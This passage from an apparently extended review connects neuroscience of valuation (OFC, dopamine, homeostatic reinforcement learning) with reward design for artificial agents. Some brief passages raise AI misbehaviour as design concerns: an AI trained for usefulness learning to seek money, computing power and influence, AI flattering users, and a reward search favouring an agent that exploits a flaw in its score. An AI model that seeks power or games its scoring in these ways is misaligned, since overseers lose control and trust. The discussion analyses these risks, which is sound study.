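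Electrical stimulation has provided the best causal evidence for value coding. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed a weak current through the OFC while monkeys considered two juices. Range adaptation predicts that the current will shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. Suppose it adds 10 spikes a second to the neurons for each juice. A juice with a narrow range, encoded at 5 spikes a second per unit of value, will seem 2 units better, while one with a wide range, encoded at 2 spikes a second per unit, will seem 5 units better. Choices did shift as predicted, which would be hard to explain if the OFC merely reflected attention or excitement. A stronger current disrupted both the valuation and the comparison, and made choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the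 comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison while leaving the values of the offers unchanged.

In rats, however, silencing the region has sometimes had no effect on choice. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues trained six rats to choose between food pellets with flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets. The rats' exchange rates between flavours ranged from 1:1 to more than 8:1 and were consistent across pairs. A virus had given neurons in the medial OFC a light-sensitive protein, so a laser could silence them from the start of a trial until the rat touched a screen. The average exchange rate was 1.65 whether the laser was on or off. The same group had already found no effect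 from silencing the lateral OFC.

A negative result is convincing only if the silencing worked. The reviewers had doubts, which the journal eLife published with the paper. One reviewer thought that testing had begun two or three weeks after the virus was injected, which seemed too early for the protein to be fully effective. The journal initially rejected the paper. Gardner and colleagues explained that testing had begun seven or eight weeks after the injection and continued for another eight, and that silencing had no effect at any stage. Silencing the same region also made the rats give up sooner when each successive reward required more work, which suggests that the laser was effective. The reviewer thought this effect was consistent but rather small, at about two trials.

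The data could exclude shifts in the exchange rate larger than about a tenth. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that the exchange rates in these choices depend on the medial OFC, but the region may still have a small influence on them.

The rats' practice might also explain the lack of an effect. They had made the same comparisons many times, and other studies suggest that the medial OFC matters when a comparison is new or the options keep changing. Gardner and colleagues examined roughly the first 30% of each session, when a pair was least familiar, and again found no effect. They conceded that this was not a fair test of whether the medial OFC matters for new or changing choices in general.

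Two later rodent studies found that silencing the OFC did affect choices. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area, which made the exchange rates between juices shift erratically and choices more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), Gore and colleagues silenced several regions in rats while the animals evaluated cues for different drinks. Silencing either the OFC or the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region, impaired their choices. The studies differ in species, rewards, training and silencing method, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict with Gardner's result.

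Kuwabara and colleagues also found that value signals in mice were tied to positions, left or right, whereas in monkeys they are tied to juices. Silencing such signals might disrupt movement rather than valuation. A December 2025 preprint by Oliver Gauld, Chaofei Bao, Ann Duan and others tries to separate the two. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *From value to movement* (2025), mice chose between a guaranteed reward and a lottery. A sound indicated how good the lottery was, and then a puff of air indicated whether it was on the left or the right. The team silenced 17 brain regions. During the valuation stage, silencing the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which researchers had linked mainly to movement, had the largest and most consistent effect.

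Silencing the ALM on one side of the brain during that stage made the mice choose worse without biasing them to the left or right. Silencing it later, as the mice prepared to move, made them favour one side. Duan calls the ALM the first rodent brain region known to play a causal role in economic decisions independently of movement. The finding doesn't show that the ALM matters more than the OFC, because the imaging that preceded the silencing covered only the upper surface of the cortex. The mice also chose between a certain option and a risky one, so the task doesn't test how they compare different kinds of goods. But the finding supports the view that choice depends on several circuits, as Gardner and colleagues had suggested.

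### Preferences without values

Some of Hayden and Niv's objections apply to almost any such experiment. Valuable things attract attention, excite the animal, make its movements more vigorous and teach it something new, so a neuron that responds to any of these effects will seem to follow value. Experimenters can control for some of these effects, but not for attention that the animal shifts without moving its eyes. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment uses only a few options, neurons that encode the identity of each option could produce this mixture by chance.

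Defenders of a distinct value signal can answer the last point with evidence from whole populations of neurons. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded from monkeys that weighed costs against benefits, and found that value and choice corresponded to separate patterns across the population. Mixed responses in single neurons are therefore compatible with a distinct value signal that other regions could read.

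Another difficulty is that researchers infer value from choice. Neurons whose activity always changes when choices change may be tracking value or only preference. To tell which, researchers would need a case where value and preference differ, and a way to establish the value without relying on choice. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". They suggest changing preferences without changing what an item is worth, for example through repeated exposure to the item. That only partly solves the problem, because someone who believes the neurons track value can always reply that exposure made the item more valuable to the chooser.

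Some researchers propose that people and animals often learn a policy directly, rather than learning values and comparing them. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they were then offered the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. Someone comparing values should choose the rewarding option, since an occasional reward is better than an occasional loss. The choice makes sense if people had learned to avoid the first option and choose the second in their original pairs.

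Hayden and Niv also cite a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw in which people saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Behaviour and learning signals in the brain suggested that people adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as they would if they were learning how much to favour one over the other.

Neither result rules out values. Palminteri and colleagues explained theirs by proposing that people learn values relative to context, so that escaping a loss counts as a gain. This dispute resembles the one about monkeys and raisins, in that defenders say the brain rescaled a value and critics say it never had one. But the experiment is evidence against a fixed scale for all outcomes, and it fits Hayden and Niv's view that the brain can calculate values when needed but usually doesn't. Even honeybee swarms, which have no frontal cortex, can settle on a nest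 site without any bee adding up all the site's qualities.

### One teaching signal or several

Researchers have a similar dispute about dopamine. In the standard account, dopamine neurons all broadcast the same single number, a reward prediction error. *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) reports support for this account in monkeys that chose between rewards of different amounts, risks and types. The responses of single dopamine neurons matched the overall value that the animals' choices implied, even when one reward was food and another was liquid.

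Other recordings show dopamine neurons responding to different things, such as an animal's position, its speed or a particular cue. Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, show that this variety is compatible with a single overall error. Suppose the brain estimates the value of a situation by adding up contributions from its features:

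V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the distance to a goal and x₂ the brightness of a light. The prediction error then divides into one part for each feature,

δᵢ = (a share of R) + γwᵢxᵢ(next situation) − wᵢxᵢ(present situation),

and the parts add up to the usual error δ. A neuron that carries the first part will respond to distance and one that carries the second will respond to light, but both will respond to reward. Differences between neurons are therefore not enough to show that the brain has several kinds of reward.

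In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice also differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in how they responded to the size of a reward. From 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue, the researchers could estimate both how much reward was likely and when it would come. This is much more information than a single average contains, but it is about the size and timing of rewards, so even an animal that only ever wanted water could use it.

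Separate signals for separate goods would be stronger evidence against the idea that the brain represents value as a single number. Grove and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found signals like this in mice. Some dopamine neurons responded to changes in hydration tens of minutes after a drink, while others responded to nutrients in the gut. The mice used the delayed hydration signal to learn which of two fluids hydrated them better. The result shows that some dopamine signals distinguish food from water, but it doesn't refute a common currency, because the brain might still combine the signals at a later stage.

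Some dopamine signals may not concern reward at all. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to move one way or the other depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine signalled the difference between the action a mouse took and the action predicted from its habits. This signal strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does after a given sound, whether or not the result is good. In the researchers' model, it can't produce reward-seeking behaviour by itself, but it works alongside the ordinary, value-based prediction error and makes the actions learned from that error into stable habits.

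### An experiment that could decide

Both sides accept that activity in the OFC and vmPFC follows subjective value in many tasks, and that animals sometimes choose by habit or rule of thumb. They disagree about whether the brain normally computes a separate number for each option before comparing them. Existing experiments rarely test this directly, because they use similar goods, familiar pairs, or displays that favour one way of choosing.

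A better experiment would give monkeys choices among very different goods, such as juice, food and time with a companion. The pairs would change from trial to trial so that neurons couldn't adapt to any one pair, and each offer would sometimes appear as a single shape and sometimes as separate bars. Researchers would first measure how much of one good the monkeys would trade for another, then use the neurons' responses to single goods to predict their responses to combinations the monkeys had never seen. If the neurons encoded the identity of each good rather than its value, their responses to single goods would give no basis for these predictions. Neurons that compare only like qualities should also respond differently from neurons that compare total value.

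Stimulation could then test whether the animals use the scale. Suppose one piece of food trades for 2 drops of juice, a minute with a companion trades for 4, and a weak current makes an offer as attractive as 4 extra drops would. If the animals use a common scale, adding 4 drops, two pieces of food or one minute of company to the other offer must each cancel the effect of the current. If the brain has learned a separate preference for each pair of goods, these additions need not all cancel it.

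The experimenters would have to keep the range of values constant, because the effect of stimulation depends on it, and allow for goods that lose value as the amount grows. They should also test both new and well-practised choices. If the three amounts cancelled the effect only in new choices, the brain would have a common currency but would stop using it once a choice became routine.

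## Evolution and other species

Even if monkeys do compare juice, food and company on one scale, a designer would still want to know why. A single scale might be a good solution for any agent that chooses among different kinds of goods. It could just as well be a way for a brain to save energy, a response to environments that no longer exist, or something our ancestors happened to have and never lost. Only the first explanation gives a designer much reason to copy the scale.

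### The best reward for a limited agent

The simulated creature that ate more when its reward function penalised thirst illustrates the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in general terms. Take an agent A, with its own way of learning and its own limits, and a set R of reward functions that it could use. Put it in an environment drawn from a range of possible environments P, and let it learn from a reward function *r* for a whole lifetime. This produces a history *h* of everything the agent observed and did, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

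r\* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)],

which means the *r* in R with the highest average fitness. The average covers both the environments the agent might find itself in and its luck once it is there. R includes the obvious candidate, which pays the agent for fitness as it earns it, so r\* can never do worse than that. It can do a great deal better.

One of their experiments simulates a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one of the dead ends contains a worm. The bird can see the worm only from the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model represents the state of the world by the bird's current view alone, so the bird can't keep track of the corridors it has already checked.

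The researchers considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a reward for novelty. It is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken twenty steps ago.

A bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of about 1.1 worms in its lifetime. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. A bird with no reward moved at random and ate an average of 60.5 worms. With the best reward function, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, the bird ate an average of 408.7. Under those weights, an action last taken twenty steps ago earns more than six times the bonus for eating a worm. Anyone inferring this bird's purpose from its reward function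 would conclude that it was built to explore.

The strength of such a reward also matters. In another experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. That small difference led it to practise opening boxes long before they contained food, so it was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open more of the time, but then it often failed to stop and eat. A designer who copied an animal's curiosity without getting its strength right could end up with an agent with the same problem.

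### When the limits change

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From some squares, it needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, while one that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. At planning depths between these two, the reward for novelty helped a great deal. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

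So the bird's curiosity made up for a lack of foresight, and a bird with enough foresight didn't need it. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general, and that an agent without limits would do best with the designer's own goal as its reward. If they are right, some of our innate drives may compensate for weaknesses that an artificial agent doesn't have. The agent will also have other weaknesses that our drives did not evolve to address.

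However, some evidence suggests that a borrowed reward can work in a new environment if the agent still has the weakness that the reward compensates for. In two further worlds, the agent's model of its surroundings was incomplete. In one, its sensors couldn't distinguish two squares inside a dark room. In the other, a giant fan blew it away from the worm, and the model could not represent the effect. A reward function that penalised going where the model made poor predictions worked well in both. With the version tuned for the dark room, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step in the world with the fan, compared with 0.081 with the version tuned there and 0.034 with a reward only for eating.

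Some changes in an agent's limits don't require a new reward. In a standard control problem, an agent has to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the agent could distinguish the arm's positions and found that much the same reward for height was best at every setting except the coarsest, where it made no difference. Height is such a direct sign of progress in this task that an agent can use it at almost any level of precision.

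### What differs for an AI

Each part of the optimal reward problem has a different content for an animal and for an artificial agent.

| Part of the problem | Animal | Artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, F | Surviving descendants | What its designers and users want |
| Environments, P | Those its ancestors lived in | Those in which people will use it |
| Agent, A | A short life and a brain that costs energy to run | A computing budget, limited training data and blind spots of its own |

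In nature, nobody writes down a fitness function. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) imitates this in a simulation where each agent inherits a reward function from its parent. The agents search for food, and their births and deaths depend on their age and energy, so the reward functions that spread should be those that make the population grow. This is a sensible way to study animals, but a designer who chose an AI's rewards this way would be selecting for agents that multiply.

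The philosopher and cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) finds the difference in F reassuring. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that animals seek dominance because their ancestors competed for scarce resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. On this view, we should worry less about AI that wants to rule us than about AI that flatters us and encourages our delusions. But the bird example shows that a good reward function may reward things that are not part of F, provided they help to increase it. Money, computing power and influence help with many of the tasks that people give to an AI, so training for usefulness might also teach an AI to seek them. Heylighen also argues against this possibility on the grounds that no agent could compute a complete utility function for the real world. That seems to miss the danger, since an agent could learn to seek these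 things by trial and error without computing such a function.

The environment can change faster than the reward function. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. As the climate warms, the plants' growing season has shifted, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare this with people's taste for calorie-dense food, which was useful when such food was scarce. In cases like the second, the learning machinery may be working perfectly, as people become very good at finding sugar.

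People and AI agents also face different limits on learning. Few people have more than a handful of children, so someone who learned only from births would have little to learn from. The economist Arthur Robson suggested that this is one reason selection favoured pleasure in eating, since a person eats thousands of meals. A company that runs thousands of copies of an agent can pool their experience, so even an event that is rare for one copy may provide plenty of data.

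### Why animals enjoy eating

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people evolved to take pleasure in things like eating, instead of wanting only descendants and working out how to have them. They show that people who fully understood the causes and odds of everything around them would do best wanting only descendants. Nobody has that understanding, so pleasure in eating is useful.

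In their model, an animal can accept or refuse a meal. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it refuses, with probability *q*. Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal, and eating has a value *y* in itself. The animal estimates the difference p − q as δ, and it eats when

y + δ > 0.

Write Δ for the true difference. Selection favours the value of *y* for which

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

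When an animal is exactly undecided between eating and refusing, the two options should be equally good for it on average. If undecided animals would usually be better off eating, those with a slightly stronger taste for food will leave more descendants.

In one example, the animal knows *p*, its chance of surviving to reproduce if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its chance if it refuses is always 1/3, but its estimate of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that takes no pleasure in eating will survive to reproduce 50% of the time. The best value for *y*, the pleasure of eating, is 1/3, which raises the figure to about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true odds would reach 55.6% without enjoying food.

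Suppose a designer builds an agent that knows the true odds and also copies the animal's taste for food. The agent eats whenever 1/3 + p − 1/3 is above zero, so it accepts every meal, however dangerous. Its success rate falls back to 50%, erasing the gain from better information. The taste corrected an error in the animal's judgement, so it harms an agent that doesn't make that error.

The model also explains why selection might adjust tastes instead of judgement. Random variation can make some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection can then favour the ones whose liking helps them most. Variation is far less likely to produce an animal born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. For AI designers, knowledge is easier to supply than tastes. A language model can learn the facts about vitamin A from text, but its designers don't have billions of years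 to tune its tastes.

Samuelson and Swinkels extend the argument to temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular hunt but poor information about the risk of famine next year. Selection would then favour a hunter who trusts his own judgement about whether to hunt but finds it hard to refuse a steak in front of him. A fixed value for steak can't produce both behaviours. Making the sight of an uneaten steak unpleasant works better, because the value of refusing then depends on what else is available. The same mechanism makes us happiest with no cashews in the room, less happy eating them, and least happy looking at them and abstaining.

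This complicates the dispute about monkeys and raisins. If a neuron's response to a food depends on the alternatives, that might be a defect in a common scale, a sign that there is no common scale, or a useful adjustment to unreliable information. A designer has little reason to copy it in any of these cases. If a shopping assistant worked this way, a shopkeeper could change its preferences by choosing which goods to display, and few people would want that.

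A second model starts from limits on feeling rather than on information. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain is finite, and that people can't tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest noticeable difference is 0.05. If happiness rises evenly as the harvest goes from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, two plans that differ by 4 pieces differ in happiness by only 0.04, so they feel the same. If today's harvests all lie between 40 and 60 pieces, and happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over that range, the same two plans differ in happiness by 0.2, and the forager can choose the better one.

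Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, the best happiness function jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single reference point, which moves as the forager learns what to expect. People would then get used to success and compare themselves with their neighbours, whose harvests also indicate what is possible. The result depends on happiness having a limited range and on people being unable to detect very small differences in it. If they could detect any difference, however small, every happiness function that rises with the harvest would lead to the same choices. A computer can store reward to many decimal places over an enormous range, so this reason for a moving reference point is much weaker for an AI. Training may create other reasons to rescale rewards, but engineers can find those by studying the training itself.

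### Worms, bees, rats and monkeys

Comparing species can help show which features of valuation are necessary. Katzen and colleagues reported in 2023 that the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, chooses between foods as if it were maximising utility. They offered worms two kinds of bacteria at various densities and found that the choices passed a consistency test for utility maximisation. An animal fails this test if some of its choices show that it prefers one combination of foods to another and other choices show the opposite preference.

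The result shows that an animal can make consistent trade-offs between foods without an OFC or any other cortex. As with Friedman's billiards player, this consistency doesn't mean that the worm's neurons compute utility.

A swimming bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is becoming scarcer or poison more concentrated. Heylighen uses this as an early example of what the psychologist Donald Campbell called a vicarious selector, an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before the action can kill the organism. Another example is the taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. Heylighen says that organisms have many of these selectors and never combine them into a one-dimensional utility. The bacterium suggests a qualification to this claim, because food and poison both affect the same decision to turn, so some amount of extra food will presumably make up for a little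 more poison. Its behaviour then has an exchange rate between the two, whether or not anything inside it counts as value.

Honeybees divide the work of choosing a nest site among many scouts. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to a swarm, including size, sunlight, wind and safety from predators. Each scout typically checks three or four of these, and estimates even those poorly. If a site seems good enough, the scout returns and advertises it, competing with other scouts to recruit supporters. The decision comes mostly from positive feedback, as supporters of a site recruit more supporters.

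A group can choose well even if none of its members has a good estimate of what the options are worth. If each of 101 scouts had a 60% chance of favouring the better of two sites, and they judged independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Real scouts influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different. Hayden and Niv take the swarm as evidence that a system can choose among complicated options without a stage that works out what each is worth. A defender of the common currency could reply that every scout reduces what it has seen to one signal of quality, and that these signals compete on equal terms. Both descriptions seem accurate. The scouts' signals share a scale, but each is a rough estimate based on a fraction of the facts.

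Hayden and Niv also point out that brains may deliberate in a similar way, with support for each option building up until one reaches a threshold. Swarms and brains are so different that they probably acquired this method separately, which suggests that a race between options is a good general way to choose. The options have to compete for something, such as neural activity or supporters, but no one has to know the full value of any of them.

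Rats and monkeys are much closer relatives, and both trade one food for another at fairly steady rates. Researchers call a region in each the OFC, but parts of the monkey's OFC have a distinct layer of small granule cells that the rat's frontal cortex lacks, so it is uncertain which areas correspond. In the experiments described earlier, rodents and monkeys also differed in their value signals and in how interfering with the region affected their choices.

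Comparing rats and monkeys gives only weak support to the idea that different brain arrangements can produce similar trade-offs. The experimenters silenced neurons in the rats but stimulated them in the monkeys, and the training and tasks also differed. A stronger test would run the same experiment in both.

These animals more clearly share a division of labour within the brain. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain far more neurons but repeat a smaller set of types. Chen and Macosko explain this with the distinction, also used by Byrnes, between a subsystem that learns and one that steers. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, whereas innate drives and reflexes each need their own circuitry because each solves a different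 problem.

If that is right, the learning part of the brain is the better candidate for a general solution, and the reward function is the part most closely fitted to a species' way of life. But the number of cell types is only indirect evidence for this, because the same deep regions also control functions unrelated to reward, such as breathing and swallowing. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles in the head to act in the right order, so some of the variety of cell types must come from tasks like these.

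### Adaptation or accident

Worms, swarms and monkeys all make workable trade-offs using very different mechanisms, which suggests that an artificial agent doesn't need any particular architecture to make them. However, a feature that evolves repeatedly is probably useful for something.

Only separate origins count as evidence for the second argument. The ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a hypothalamus and a pallium, the structure that includes the cortex in mammals. Mice, monkeys and people inherited the division between learning and steering from that ancestor, so they count as one example. Fruit flies also have a learning centre, the mushroom body, which provides a second example if it arose independently. Even many separate origins would only show that a feature helped animals survive and reproduce. Dominance hierarchies, for example, appear in many social animals, but that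 isn't a reason to give an AI a drive to climb one.

A feature may also be widespread without ever having been useful. In a 1979 paper, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. They described St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Setting a dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, and the artists fitted their figures into them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had created the spaces for the mosaics.

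The brain's common scale of value could be a by-product of having only one body. An animal can walk in only one direction at a time, and it uses the same muscles to reach food and water, so it must eventually choose between them. Whatever mechanism makes that choice will look to an observer like an exchange rate, even if selection never favoured a common scale as such. An AI that can run several copies of itself at once may not have that constraint. It would still face trade-offs over money or time, but it could handle them in other ways.

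The same warning applies to the economic models, which work out the best design under certain limits and assume that selection arrived at it. Samuelson and Swinkels, however, claim only that evolution finds solutions that are hard to improve by small steps, and Rayo and Becker acknowledge that it can stop at a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best. A harder problem is that plausible explanations are easy to produce. One model traces the influence of context on value to poor information, and the other to the limited range of happiness. Finding that context affects value therefore doesn't confirm either model, and would be equally compatible with the effect being an accident.

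Heylighen is more hopeful about what evolution achieved. He compares innate values with institutional measures such as exam results or scientists' publication counts. People soon learn to improve their scores on these measures without doing what the measures were meant to encourage. A sweet taste can also mislead, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but natural selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically. Over time it has also added mechanisms that compensate for the failings of older ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and a mechanism that evolved later lets it recognise and avoid the thorn bush.

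AI designers may be safer using several imperfect checks than one, provided the checks fail in different circumstances. They don't have to keep the checks separate, because a formula can combine them. The particular checks humans inherited aren't necessarily reliable. Selection removed mistakes that left our ancestors with fewer descendants in the places where they lived. It could not have removed mistakes that became possible only with refined sugar, and it did not tend to remove cruelty that helped our ancestors reproduce.

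There may never have been a single best design for natural selection to favor. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) points out that animals of the same species differ consistently in how they balance speed against accuracy or cooperation against competition. Improving on one goal often means giving up some of another, which means many strategies can be equally good. In simulations by some of the same researchers, populations evolved a range of strategies that performed equally well, and how sharply the agents could see affected how much their strategies varied. An animal's strategy may then depend largely on its early experience or on luck. An AI designer who studied one brain in detail could mistake that brain's balance of goals for the only acceptable one.

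Designers can investigate which features are worth having in a way that biologists mostly cannot, by setting up the optimal reward problem for their own agent and relaxing one limit at a time, as Sorg and colleagues did with planning. If a brain-like feature stops helping once the agent has more memory or foresight, its value to animals is no reason to include it in an agent that has plenty of both.

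The method has two drawbacks. First, Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions one after another, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that such an exhaustive search does not scale, although faster methods exist. Second, somebody must supply F. Counting worms is easy, but a score for lasting concern for other people would have to distinguish real concern from a good imitation. The search would favour whichever agent scored highest, even if it had only found a flaw in the score.

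## Artificial agents with and without brain-like valuation

Engineers can also build a proposed feature of animal valuation into an agent and observe how it behaves. Most of these experiments use tiny simulated worlds. Large language models provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers have found patterns inside them that resemble the brain's value signals but that nobody deliberately built in.

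### Hunger as a formula

The standard model of reward based on bodily needs comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe the body as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point h\*, its ideal value. The drive measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

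D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where *n* and *m* are constants. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 1 unit short of water and 2 units short of food has a drive of √(1 + 16), or about 4.12. Drinking enough to make up the water shortfall lowers its drive to 4, a reward of 0.12. Eating enough to make up the food shortfall instead lowers it to 1, a reward of 3.12. If the animal had not been hungry, the same drink would have earned a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin favour constants of this kind because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and because one strong need can make it less rewarding to satisfy another.

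They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. Over a long life the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it does best by keeping every later drive small, especially the early ones. Without discounting, the total reward is just the first drive minus the last, however high the drive rises in between. The reward at each step is nearly the safe kind that Ng and colleagues identified, which depends on changes rather than levels. Their version would multiply the new drive by γ, and the reward would then have no effect on the best policy. Leaving out that γ gives the agent a lasting preference for a low drive.

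The theory fits some odd behaviour in animals. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but animals given it daily after the same cue gradually stopped cooling down. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that learns from drive reduction also warms itself in advance, because this keeps it closer to its set point.

Homeostatic agents appeal to designers because they have a reason to stop once their needs are met. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites simulations by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. The drive is still a single number, though. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that a designer can treat hunger as part of the environment, which makes a hungry agent an ordinary reinforcement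 learner.

### Four learners in one body

Suppose an agent needs four resources, each concentrated near a different corner of a grid. Its internal level of each resource starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 on every step and has a set point of 5. If the agent stays in one corner, it satisfies one need while the other three get worse.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents in this world. One learned from a single reward, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other contained four learners, each rewarded for reducing one need. Each learner estimated how good every move would be for its need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total. The two agents had about the same number of adjustable parameters, and the researchers chose the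 discount factor that suited the single-reward agent best.

The agents ran for 30,000 steps, and their score was their average distance from the set points over the second half. The single-reward agent needed a long period of random moves at the start to do well. The agent with four learners needed almost none, and still matched or beat the best single-reward agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner makes the agent explore places that the others also learn from. When hunger dominates the total, the agent walks to the food, and the other three learners get information about a corner that their own estimates would not have led the agent to visit.

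In another test, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The single-reward agent lost control of its other needs and did not clearly recover, whereas the agent with four learners kept them near their set points. The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments, and that agents with separate learners coped better as the number of needs grew. These results measure how well an agent looks after itself and don't show how it would treat anyone else.

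Hamidi and Deacon cite both papers as evidence for keeping objectives separate. But the agent with four learners still combines its objectives, adding them when it makes a choice instead of in the reward. It compares the totals on one scale, which only makes sense if a unit of water is worth the same as a unit of food in every learner's estimates. That is close to a common currency in the narrow sense that neuroscientists dispute.

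The two agents also had slightly different rewards. With the constants used in the 2022 paper, each separate learner's drive is the square of its own deviation, but the single reward comes from the square root of the summed fourth powers. Fixing a level at 20 puts it 15 above its set point. If another need is then 1 unit short, making up the shortfall gives the separate learner a reward of 1, but gives the single-reward agent only √(15⁴ + 1) − 15², or about 0.002. The single-reward agent therefore gained almost nothing from meeting its other needs, which may explain much of its collapse. A designer could avoid this by basing the single reward on the sum of the squares instead. Comparing the four learners with an agent that used that reward would be fairer.

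Separate estimates helped in a different way in the submarine task that Shah and Jeewa studied, which also tested performance. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps the objectives apart and learns many trade-offs at once, learned much faster than the weighted formulas, though all reached similar final scores. It has to store a lot for every situation, so it scales badly to larger worlds.

### Sharing food

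In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used bodily needs to study concern for others. Their simplest world copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent has food and, on each step, can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy becomes low with probability 0.1 on each step unless the agent eats, and the episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

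When the agent's reward depended only on its own drive, it hardly ever passed the food. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It shared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner).

In this world, a low-energy agent has a drive of about 3.00 and a high-energy agent about 0.05. If the agent has high energy and its partner does not, passing the food lowers their combined drive by about 1.47. The agent risks becoming hungry itself, but that risk adds only about 0.29 to the combined drive on average. If both are hungry, eating first lowers the combined drive more. An agent with the combined drive that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food more often than necessary, as a precaution.

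The result is partly true by construction, since the researchers rewarded the agent for its partner's welfare. The more informative finding is that knowing about another's need had no effect on an agent that received no reward for relieving it. This experiment did measure behaviour towards others, which is closer to measuring safety than scoring how well an agent stays fed. It also used a single reward number throughout, so sharing depended on what that number included rather than on how many numbers there were.

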